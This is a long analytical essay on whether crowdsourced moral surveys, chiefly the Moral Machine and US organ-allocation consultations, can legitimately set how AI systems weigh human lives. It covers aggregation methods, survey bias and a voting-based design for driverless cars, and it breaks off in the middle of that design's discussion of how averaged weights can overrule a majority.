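# Can crowdsourced moral judgments legitimately specify how AI systems weigh human lives?

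## What it means to set the value of lives by survey

Crowdsourced moral judgments are answers to moral questions that researchers or public bodies collect from many people, usually online, and treat as data. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have proposed building these answers into automated systems that affect who lives and dies, such as driverless cars and programs that match donor organs to patients. The best-known collection is the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars that gathered some 40 million answers. The proposal meets a practical need, because engineers have to put some rule into these systems and moral philosophers do not agree on one. It also raises a problem of authority, because the results may determine whether people who never answered the survey live or die.

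Suppose a car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit one child, and if it swerves, it will hit two people in their seventies. Suppose also that a hundred people have already answered a survey about simpler cases, each a choice between one person and another. Sixty spared a child over a middle-aged adult, and 41 spared an older person over the same adult. An engineer can treat those shares as odds and convert them into moral weights. Odds of 60 to 40 make the child count 1.5 times as much as the adult, and odds of 41 to 59 make the older person count about 0.7 times as much. The engineer then programs the car to add up the weights of the people on each path and take the path with the smaller total. The two older people total about 1.4 and the child 1.5, so the car swerves.

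The figures are invented, but the steps are common, and they add moral assumptions that no respondent stated. If sixty people out of a hundred choose the child, many of them may have thought it close to a tie, and none of them need think a child is worth one and a half adults. No one was asked about two lives against one. Every respondent might believe that the number of lives comes first and that age matters only when the numbers are equal. They would have given the same answers, and the car would do the opposite of what they all wanted.

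The instruction also works only if the car can identify who is in front of it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, write that such cars would need "a sort of 'moral status detector'". Early systems fell well short of that. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, cites the self-driving vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software had apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object.

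### Counting people and ranking them

The invented rule mixes two kinds of judgment. One is counting people, where everybody is worth the same and only the number on each path matters. The other is ranking people by personal features such as age, sex, disability or social status.

A test that Savulescu and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls supports treating a preference for saving more people differently from a preference for saving women. In this test, you choose a rule without knowing which person in the crash you will be. Saving the larger group gives you a better chance of surviving, but a rule that favours women might not help you, since you might be a man. Some people object to deciding by numbers, however. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five, so that all six have an even chance.

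Still, ranking lives, unlike counting them, risks making the same people lose every time. In research by one of the three philosophers, respondents asked whom to save in an emergency always put non-disabled people ahead of disabled people, even when the disability was mild. A system built on that answer would put disabled people behind non-disabled people in every queue it managed.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. Predicted survival after an operation looks like a quantity, but it depends on the patient's age and health. The same is true of the quality-adjusted life year, the unit that British health rationing uses to combine length and quality of life.

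### Open weights and hidden ones

The United States allocates donor lungs using a score whose weights are set in public. Each patient on the waiting list receives a score for each donor organ, and the patient with the most points comes first. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the allocation rules, prepared for this system by asking people what should count. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the answers of 196 participants, most of them transplant professionals or patients. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average. The score came into use in 2023. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), gives the weights and a later revision that shifts points towards short travel distances.

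| What earns points | Participants' weights, 2020 (%) | Score before revision (%) | Revised score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having once donated an organ | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficient placement, such as a short journey | 10 | 10 | 15 |

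(The participants' published weights add up to 98. They were also judging survival one year after the transplant, where the score looks five years ahead.)

The older rules also had weights, but nobody had written them down. The research firm RTI International estimated them from records of past matches. Distance accounted for 81% of the implied weight when the comparison ran from a patient at the donor hospital to one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that this range is extreme, but distance still outweighed every other factor over shorter ranges. The network's ethics committee says in OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* that one advantage of the new score is that anyone can see how much each attribute matters relative to the others. That seems right, and it is a reason to write weights down no matter who chooses them.

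Hospital triage, the sorting of patients when treatment is scarce, can take the same explicit form. Johnston and colleagues, cited in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), designed a method for collecting preferences about which Covid-19 patients to treat first and tried it on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In other systems the choice is easy to miss. A driverless car between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose its position in the lane, and moving closer to the lorry makes the cyclist a little safer and the passenger a little less safe. No single journey looks like a moral dilemma, but over millions of journeys the choice of position affects how many of the dead are cyclists. A language model (a program trained on a vast body of writing to produce text) can also favour one patient over another when a user describes two and asks who should have the kidney. *Who Gets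 the Kidney?* (2025) compares human and machine choices in cases like this. Such a system can favour some lives over others without containing a table of weights that anyone could inspect.

### How answers become a ranking

Most of these surveys use pairwise comparison, in which the respondent sees two outcomes, two patients or two groups and judges which should come first. A researcher can use a series of these answers to estimate what the respondent seems to value and predict their answer to a new case, as *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) explains. When the system will serve many people, the designers also have to combine everyone's judgments into one ranking, set of weights or decision, a step called aggregation.

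The same answers can produce different winners depending on the method of combining them. In a simple example, three voters compare a child with the sickest adult on the list. They use the transplant network's scale, on which 1 means that the two matter equally and 9 is the strongest preference. Ana puts the child ahead at 9. Ben and Chloe each put the adult ahead, but only at 2. By majority vote, the adult wins two to one. A common alternative for ratings on this scale is to multiply them and take the root, which for three ratings is the cube root. Ana's answer counts as 9, and the other two count as ½ each because they favour the adult. The product is 2.25, and its cube root is about 1.3. Anything above 1 favours the child, so the child wins.

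If there is a third patient, the adult who has waited longest, a majority vote may produce no ranking. Suppose Ana ranks the child first, then the longest-waiting adult, then the sickest. Ben's order is sickest, child, longest-waiting, and Chloe's is longest-waiting, sickest, child. Two of the three prefer the sickest adult to the child, two prefer the child to the longest-waiting adult, and two prefer the longest-waiting adult to the sickest. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A system that has to act needs a rule for breaking them, which the three voters' rankings don't provide.

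A more ordinary version of this problem arose in the lung exercise. Hospital professionals made up 44% of participants, so the raw totals leaned towards their views. Alcorn therefore also presented results that gave six groups equal weight, which are the ones shown in the table. People who work for organ procurement organisations ranked earlier organ donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. How much a past donation should count therefore depends partly on how much weight each group's opinion gets, which the survey cannot determine.

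Some surveys narrow the answers further by forcing a choice between two outcomes, with no way to treat them equally or to abstain. The Moral Machine used this format. Under forced choice, Ana's 9 and Ben's 2 each become one vote, and a fourth voter who thought the patients had equal claims would still have to pick one. In the work behind *Indecision Modeling* (2020), participants deciding who should receive a kidney could flip a coin instead, and some did. They may have thought a coin flip was fair, but the paper's models suggest that people sometimes flip largely to escape a hard decision, and perhaps the responsibility for it. A forced choice would not record either reason. The difference matters for policy because the first is a moral view that a system could adopt, while the second is closer to a refusal to answer.

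### Right, accepted and legitimate

People arguing about these surveys often conflate three questions: whether the rule is morally correct, whether people will accept it, and whether it is legitimate. A rule is legitimate if the people who made it had the standing to make it and used a procedure that gives those affected a reason to go along with it even when they disagree.

The word "legitimacy" is confusing because it has two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces one to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in it. Legitimacy in this sense is close to acceptance, and a good opinion poll could measure it. The other use is normative and concerns whether power is justified, whatever people believe. A patient who loses a place in the queue is asking about legitimacy in this second sense.

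A legitimate decision can be a bad one, but philosophers disagree about whether a good decision can be illegitimate. Rawls holds that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. Philip Pettit holds that even a just order is illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way. On Pettit's view, an engineer who found exactly the right weights and quietly installed them would still have wronged the people subject to them. Savulescu and colleagues point out that even an unpopular law can be legitimate in a democracy if the public took part in the process that produced it, for instance by electing the legislators.

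The recent dispute over lung allocation raises all three questions. In October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in organs going to patients outside the official order, which coincided with the introduction of the new score. In November the network's board voted to raise the score's weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the specialist lung committee had unanimously opposed the rule itself because its members feared that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. Acceptance was in doubt both before and after the vote: organisations were already departing from the score's order, and a public comment on the revised version lists seventeen patient groups against it. The board had also acted without the customary period of prior public comment. LifeLink of Florida's submission on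 HRSA's page addressed only how the decision was made, asking why the board had overruled its own committee, a complaint that even someone who preferred 15% could share.

LaCroix objects that when engineers test a machine's ethics by comparing its choices with survey averages, they use the survey as a stand-in for moral facts but measure agreement with a certain set of people. He grants that someone who denies that there are objective moral facts may regard social acceptability as the nearest thing available, but he criticizes researchers for so often presenting social acceptability as moral fact.

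### Four uses for a public judgment

Whether a survey is good enough depends on how it is used. The most modest use is as evidence of what people will tolerate. A regulator who plans to override public opinion benefits from knowing how strong it is. Even for this use, the wording of the question matters, because approving of a rule is different from living under it. Savulescu and colleagues describe earlier work by members of the Moral Machine team in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. When asked what they would buy, participants rated a car that protected them and their families 50 out of 100, and gave one that would sacrifice them a median rating of 19.

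A more ambitious use treats public judgments as evidence of what is right. Savulescu and colleagues defend a qualified version of this. Moral philosophers themselves rely on intuitions about cases, so they have no good ground for excluding everyone else's, and an intuition shared across cultures gains some support from that. But the support lapses if the intuition turns out to come from prejudice or from the wording of the question. Views about women and race that hardly anyone would now defend were once almost universal. So a large majority is not enough evidence of what is right, and the researcher also needs some idea of why people answered as they did.

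Public judgments can also serve as advice to a decision maker who has to answer for the result, as they did in the lung exercise. Alcorn told the committee to remember that "this is not a public opinion survey" and to read the written comments alongside the ratings. Participants gave urgency on the waiting list a weight of 18%, the committee's own members gave it 27%, and the adopted score gave it 25%. The weight for earlier donors fell from the participants' 11% to 5%. Whether or not these changes were improvements, a known body could be asked to defend them. Savulescu and colleagues propose a similar stage for driverless cars, in which citizens, ethicists, lawyers and officials test the survey results against competing moral theories before anyone writes policy.

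At the far end, the public's combined answer is a binding specification. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using the Moral Machine's data. According to LaCroix, their idea was that a machine could make decisions without any agreed moral principles if it had the pooled answers of enough people. Three of them had also worked on the Moral Machine survey, which was originally meant only to describe people's opinions, according to its co-author Edmond Awad.

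The more directly a survey's answers decide the outcome, the more its flaws matter, because fewer people can correct for them. When the transplant network repeated its exercise for kidneys, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reported 431 participants, of whom 65% were transplant hospital professionals and 1% were classed as "general public/other". A committee seeking informed advice can use a sample like that, but it would be a very odd group to settle the question by vote.

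## The Moral Machine survey and what it measured

The Moral Machine took answers from anyone who visited its website, whereas the transplant network consulted a few hundred people, most of them professionals or patients. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions about driverless-car crashes from people in 233 countries and territories. They wanted to know what the public expected of such cars before manufacturers and regulators settled the matter. They designed the survey as a "serious game" that visitors could share with friends.

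### Thirteen crashes to a session

The site opened in English in June 2016, and by March 2017 the team had added nine more languages. In its main mode, a visitor saw two pictures of a car that could not avoid killing someone. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. Each group contained one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which included children, old people, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, "large" men and women, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

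A session had 13 of these dilemmas. Twelve tested six of the survey's nine factors, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In each of those twelve, the software also randomly varied the other three factors: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random. There were about 26 million possible combinations, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same crash twice.

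Everything in the pictures was certain. A character who looked like a child was a child, and whoever the car hit died. The researchers admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they also deliberately left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely, because they wanted visitors to face a hard choice with no fully satisfying answer.

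### Reading a preference off the clicks

The researchers turned the clicks into preferences by calculating an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the change in a group's probability of being spared when one feature changes, for example from old to young, averaged over everything else that varied. Because the features varied randomly, young groups were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally or sitting in the car, so a gap in how often the two were spared must come from their ages.

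The effect of age was 0.49, meaning the probability that visitors spared the younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the older ones. Since exactly one group survives each crash, visitors spared the younger group about 75 times in 100 and the older group about 25.

Very different publics could spare the younger group about 75% of the time. In one, everyone spares the young in three out of four cases. In another, 49% of people always spare the young, and the other 51% ignore age and so spare each group about half the time. The second public produces nearly the same result as the first, although most of its members think age shouldn't count.

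The effect also doesn't measure how people weigh age against numbers. In the dilemmas that tested age, both groups were the same size, such as three children and three pensioners. Only the fully random dilemma could set two old people against one child, the choice facing the invented car in the previous section.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young conflicts with a German guideline that prohibits distinctions by age. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Researchers have since measured the choices of language models against all nine effects, for instance in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

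Awad and colleagues also ranked the individual characters by how often visitors spared each one when it appeared alone, compared with an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest. The criminal ranked near the bottom, below the dog. Hardly anyone would propose that a car run over a convicted thief to save a dog, and the researchers do not propose it. They included the criminal mostly to make the game less repetitive. But this result came from the same responses as the preference for children, so anyone who wants to act on one and discard the other needs a reason from outside the survey data.

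### Who answered

Participants were self-selected. Of those who played, 492,921 filled in an optional demographic questionnaire, and most of these were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To check how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's mix of age, sex, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which was already one of the weakest. None of the six respondent traits they examined reversed a preference either. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

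The surplus of young men therefore probably did not create the main results. However, reweighting cannot correct for whatever made some people play and others stay away. Someone who found it repugnant to pick victims by age or wealth may have closed the page after the first crash scenario, and giving more weight to other people of the same age and income does not recover that person's view. The researchers say policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer, though they add that the sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy public most likely to adopt driverless cars early. This is only a partial defence, because driverless cars can also hit pedestrians who never wanted one.

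### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one combines Latin America with France and some territories with French ties. Respondents in Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status than those in Southern countries. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people more strongly than the other two groups did, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

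Countries differ mostly in how strong their preferences are, which is easy to miss because the project's website scores them relative to each other. Of the 117 countries ranked, the one with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces the website's scores for four countries.

| Country | Sparing more people | Sparing the young | Sparing higher status |
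|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Japan's zero puts it last in a ranking. Japanese visitors still tended to save the larger group.

Several of the differences between countries correlate with other features of those countries. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more lives (a rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match) and for saving the young (0.43). People in countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally, but that correlation is only 0.30, and the five countries that a KPMG report judged most ready for driverless cars were split. The Netherlands and Singapore were harder on jaywalkers than the world average, while the United States, Sweden and Britain were more lenient.

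Awad and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. The data are reliable up to a point, since random clicking would not correlate with income or institutions. But if the site attracted similar young men in every country, countries could still fall in roughly the right order even if every national figure was wrong.

The correlation with economic inequality matters more for anyone who wants to program cars to follow the survey's answers. Across 98 countries, visitors from those with a wider gap between rich and poor more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people (a correlation of 0.41). The researchers suggest that people who encounter inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both the inequality a country tolerates and the inequality its people endorse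 in the survey.

If the first explanation is right, the preference is a by-product of living in an unequal society and is weak evidence of whom a car ought to save. The second explanation is less damaging, but it applies equally to the countries with egalitarian answers, where people also learned their norms from their surroundings. So the correlation alone does not show which countries are wrong. To decide that, we need to judge independently whether being rich gives someone a better claim to survive, and I suspect few people in any of the three clusters would argue in public that it does.

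Whichever explanation is true, a car tuned to each country's answers would give homeless people the least protection in the places where they are probably already worst off. Similarly, visitors favoured women less in countries where women have poorer prospects of health and survival. The measure of those prospects also reflects the killing of baby girls and sex-selective abortion.

The team later used the same website to collect answers to older, simpler dilemmas. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people about three cases in which a runaway boxcar would otherwise kill five people. On average across the countries, 81% would flip a switch to divert it towards one person. When that person's body was needed to stop the boxcar, 72% would still flip the switch, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge to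 stop it. Support fell in this order in all 42 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a separate study by Bago and colleagues, which also found more support for sacrifice at the switch than on the footbridge in all 45 countries it covered.

Levels of support varied a good deal and were much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. They were higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, perhaps because people who can replace lost friends have less to lose by holding a view that makes them seem untrustworthy. Awad and colleagues think the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. Either way, a shared order of three cases doesn't establish in which of them a car should act. The sample also had the familiar skew. Of the roughly 20,000 people who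 described themselves, 75% were men and 75% were under 32.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full Moral Machine on nationally representative samples in many countries. The nearest recent study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), instead had almost 11,000 people in eight countries decide how a car should distribute risk between road users. Their preferences were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority did not simply minimize the probability of an accident. Cultures may disagree more about who should die than about who should bear a small extra risk, but this is only a guess because the two projects differ in so many ways.

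### What happens when people can choose equality

The Moral Machine had no option for visitors who thought a car should ignore a pedestrian's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this omission produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They recruited American and British samples that roughly matched each country's population, and 2,352 people passed their attention checks. About half had to say which of two groups a car should kill, as in the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

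The people without the third option gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors. When asked whether to save men or women, 87.7% of them chose women. Of the people who could also choose to treat the two equally, 97.9% did. These results are compatible, since someone may favour women if a choice is unavoidable and still not want a car to make it. When the question was about age, 77.3% of those offered equality chose it. Equality was their most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

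A second study, with 843 Americans, mentioned killing in the third option, under which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. A third study asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. Most (89.9%) preferred the car that considered only the structure of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve, to one that also considered personal features.

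Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would infer that the public wanted cars that discriminate by race. They think the same reasoning applies to age, sex and wealth.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argues that the alternative survey had a bias of its own. In its first study, the word "kill" appeared in both unequal options but not in the equal one. The researchers could just as accurately have described the equal option as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When the second study used more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The team also argues that visitors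 who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen on other grounds. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. That is true, but it is a lot to expect visitors to think of this strategy and stick to it while looking at pictures of children.

The reply also included previously unpublished data. After finishing their 13 crashes, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, and its middle meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. The only clear reversal was on status, where people who had favoured executives in the crashes set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues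 accept that people's choices in the crashes may have reflected a bias that they would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Users had just chosen between victims in 13 dilemmas, and the sliders' starting positions may have pulled their answers towards those choices. The middle of the slider had no label, so it could also have meant "no opinion". Even so, the two teams agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. When people can ask for equal treatment on sex, fitness and status, most do, including on the Moral Machine's own website. I think Bigman and Gray have the better argument on these traits, but not on age, where people's answers change with the wording.

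A later experiment shows how much support for impartiality can change with the wording. "Treat equally" does not specify which way a car should steer, so Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with rules that do. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. On average, 90% of their 102 participants chose one of these impartial rules over ranking people by sex, and 74% chose one over ranking a doctor against a homeless person. Only 41% did so for age, and the rest wanted to save the child. Across three wordings, support for impartiality on age fell from 77% to 61% to 41%, while on sex it fell only from 98% to 93% to 90%. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable. But if the wording can change which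 view has a majority, the survey has not found a settled public view about age.

The choice of impartial rule also matters. Staying on course was the most popular, at 76% against 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is not, staying on course kills the woman. This is impartial in that nobody considered her sex, but it does not give her an equal chance. If a child and his mother are both in the way and swerving would save one of them, a car that always stays on course kills both.

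Even the preference for saving more lives may depend on the other options available. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), in *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, ran three experiments that included a rule giving passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival, and found robust support for it. The Moral Machine could not have detected support for this rule, which is close to the strict egalitarian's coin toss.

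### Other people's cars

Moral Machine visitors judged crashes as outsiders who were not in the car and knew nobody on the crossing. Three members of the team had already studied how judgments change when the respondent is the passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six surveys of Americans on Mechanical Turk. The figures in the previous section come from this work, in which most people thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians but few were keen to buy such a car.

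Only 23% of people approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but the share rose as more lives were at stake. On average, people still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale when they imagined a family member in the car with them. In another of the surveys, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

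This is a social dilemma because everyone wants other people to drive the car that saves the most lives but wants to ride in the one that protects its passengers. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, but participants' average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate its programming and 21 if the government required it to minimize deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law could increase deaths by delaying the adoption of driverless cars. If these cars prevent most accidents, as their supporters expect, the delay could kill more people than a better rule for rare dilemmas would save.

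They cautioned that attitudes might change, since the public had only begun to think about the issue. But the same gap has appeared outside the United States. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China and found a significant difference between how they wanted cars designed and what they would buy. Anyone planning to follow public opinion therefore has to choose which opinion to follow. The same person can think a rule is right, refuse to buy a car that obeys it and oppose a law that would require it, but the Moral Machine recorded only what people thought the car should do.

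The conflict may be milder in ordinary traffic, where a car distributes small risks and rarely has to choose a victim. In a hypothetical example from Awad and colleagues, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two new programs would each cut the total to 20 deaths, but one would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists and the other 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. They acknowledge that the Moral Machine's data do not show which program is better, and offer the data as a starting point for studying the question. In a representative German survey that used everyday traffic situations, Krügel and Uhl found that people were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

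## A voting system for driverless cars and how it treats minorities

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues turn the Moral Machine's answers into a system for programming a car. A car can't hold a referendum in the middle of a crash, so the system has to estimate beforehand how voters would judge crashes that none of them has seen. It has four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
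2. Fit a set of weights to each person's answers.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single set.
4. In a crash, score the available outcomes with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

### From answers to weights

For the first step, the researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website, or about 14 per person. They described every outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty are counts of each type of character, such as girls, male athletes or dogs. The other three record the total number of characters, whether they are in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

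Each voter has 23 weights, one for each number describing an outcome. To score an outcome, the system multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. For an outcome x and weights β, the score is β·x.

People sometimes contradict themselves, so the model of a voter has to leave room for chance. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone on how people compare things. It assumes that a voter perceives an outcome's score plus a random error, and that the errors follow a bell curve. The probability that the voter chooses x over z is then

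P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84% and a lead of 2 gives 98%.

Suppose we describe each outcome by its survivors, and a voter's weights are 1 for a child and 0.5 for an older adult. Between one child and one older adult, the child scores 0.5 higher, so the model predicts that this voter will save the child 69% of the time. Between one child and two older adults, the scores are equal, so the prediction is 50%.

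To fit the weights, the computer runs this calculation in reverse, searching for the weights that would have made the voter's actual answers most probable. The mathematics of the model guarantees that the search can't get stuck on weights that are better only than nearby alternatives, which matters with 1.3 million voters to fit.

This convenience requires every feature to contribute separately. A voter might want a car to be hard on adults who cross illegally but forgiving towards children who do the same. The model has one weight for crossing illegally and one for each type of child, so it can't make the weight for crossing illegally depend on whether the person is a child. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer model would need new methods for fitting and averaging.

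### One averaged voter

A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to act, too little time to evaluate 1.3 million models. The third step therefore replaces them with their average, β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N, which the researchers can compute in advance. The car then only has to calculate β̄·x for each outcome and choose the outcome with the largest value.

Nobody votes at that point, and the claim that this is a voting system rests on a theorem about a hypothetical population whose rankings follow the averaged model, errors included. In that population, the option with the highest score will win or tie for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including a simple count of first choices and the Borda count, which gives an option more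 points the higher each voter ranks it.

The proof pairs each ranking that puts option a above option b with an otherwise identical ranking in which a and b have swapped places. If a has the higher score, the first ranking in each pair is at least as common as the second under the model. No rule that meets the three conditions can then elect b and reject a.

The averaged model also avoids a well-known oddity of the Borda count, which is that ruling out some options can change the order of the rest. It does so by giving each option a single score that stays the same whichever other options are available. Under the Borda count, suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With four points for first place and none for last, x beats y by 6 to 5 for each pair of opposing voters. If u and v turn out to be impossible, first place is worth two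 points, and the same voters elect y by 3 to 2. A car that used the Borda count might therefore change its choice between two manoeuvres because it had ruled out a third.

But the theorem doesn't address whether we should accept the averaged voter as a stand-in for everyone. It shows only that once we do, the choice of voting rule no longer matters. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three voters whose preferences among transplant patients formed a cycle, would cause no trouble here, because averaging removes the disagreement that produced the cycle and leaves scores, which can always be put in order.

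Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's designers, later worked on a related problem in language models, which developers often train by fitting one scoring model to many people's comparisons of possible replies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard model for this, a close relative of Thurstone-Mosteller, and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements of voting theory. It also introduces new rules with stronger guarantees. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), offers a practical algorithm that contradicts unanimous or majority preferences less often, though it still sometimes does.

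### What the 98% measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 invented dilemmas. For each one, they picked voters at random from the 1.3 million fitted models, drew a ranking from each voter's model and found the winner by Borda count. They then checked whether the averaged weights chose the same outcome. The outcomes matched 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

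These figures measure how faithfully the average summarises the fitted models, not whether the car chose rightly or even as the voters would have wanted. The researchers say they couldn't test the latter on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the real 1.3 million people would choose in a new case. If the fitted models misrepresent the voters, the averaged weights and the benchmark will share the error and can still show 98% agreement.

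Many of the individual models may well have been poor. The researchers simulated voters whose true weights they knew and checked how often the fitted weights led to the right collective winner. With 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, they did so 74.6% of the time, and with 100 comparisons, 88.2% of the time. The Moral Machine data had more than 20 features and fewer than 15 answers per voter, but it also had far more voters, which should reduce the effect of random errors.

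Fourteen answers are too few to determine a voter's 23 weights. Usually, many different sets of weights correctly predict every answer. Doubling the weights in such a set improves the fit, because the model then assigns higher probabilities to the same choices. The size of a voter's weights can therefore depend on when the software stops searching, or on a penalty the programmers add to keep the numbers small. This matters because larger weights have more influence on an average, as the next example shows.

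Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, developed a model that learns more from a small number of answers. It treats each person as a member of a group, such as a country, assumes that individual weights vary around a group average, and learns the average and the individual weights together. They trained it on people's first eight Moral Machine answers and had it predict the other five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 to 128 people, while those of a model that fitted each person separately did not.

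The method predicts the average respondent better because it assumes that people resemble their group. This is a good guess for someone with ordinary views, but someone with unusual views will look more ordinary than they are, since eight answers are seldom enough to outweigh the group. The method may therefore obscure the views of the minorities whose treatment is in question.

### One voter against two

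Averaging weights can give a different result from counting votes. For example, suppose three voters compare two outcomes, x and z, which differ only in that x has a feature z lacks. Two voters give the feature a weight of +1 and the third gives it −3. In a vote, x wins by two to one. But the weights average to −1/3, so the system chooses z, which only the third voter prefers.

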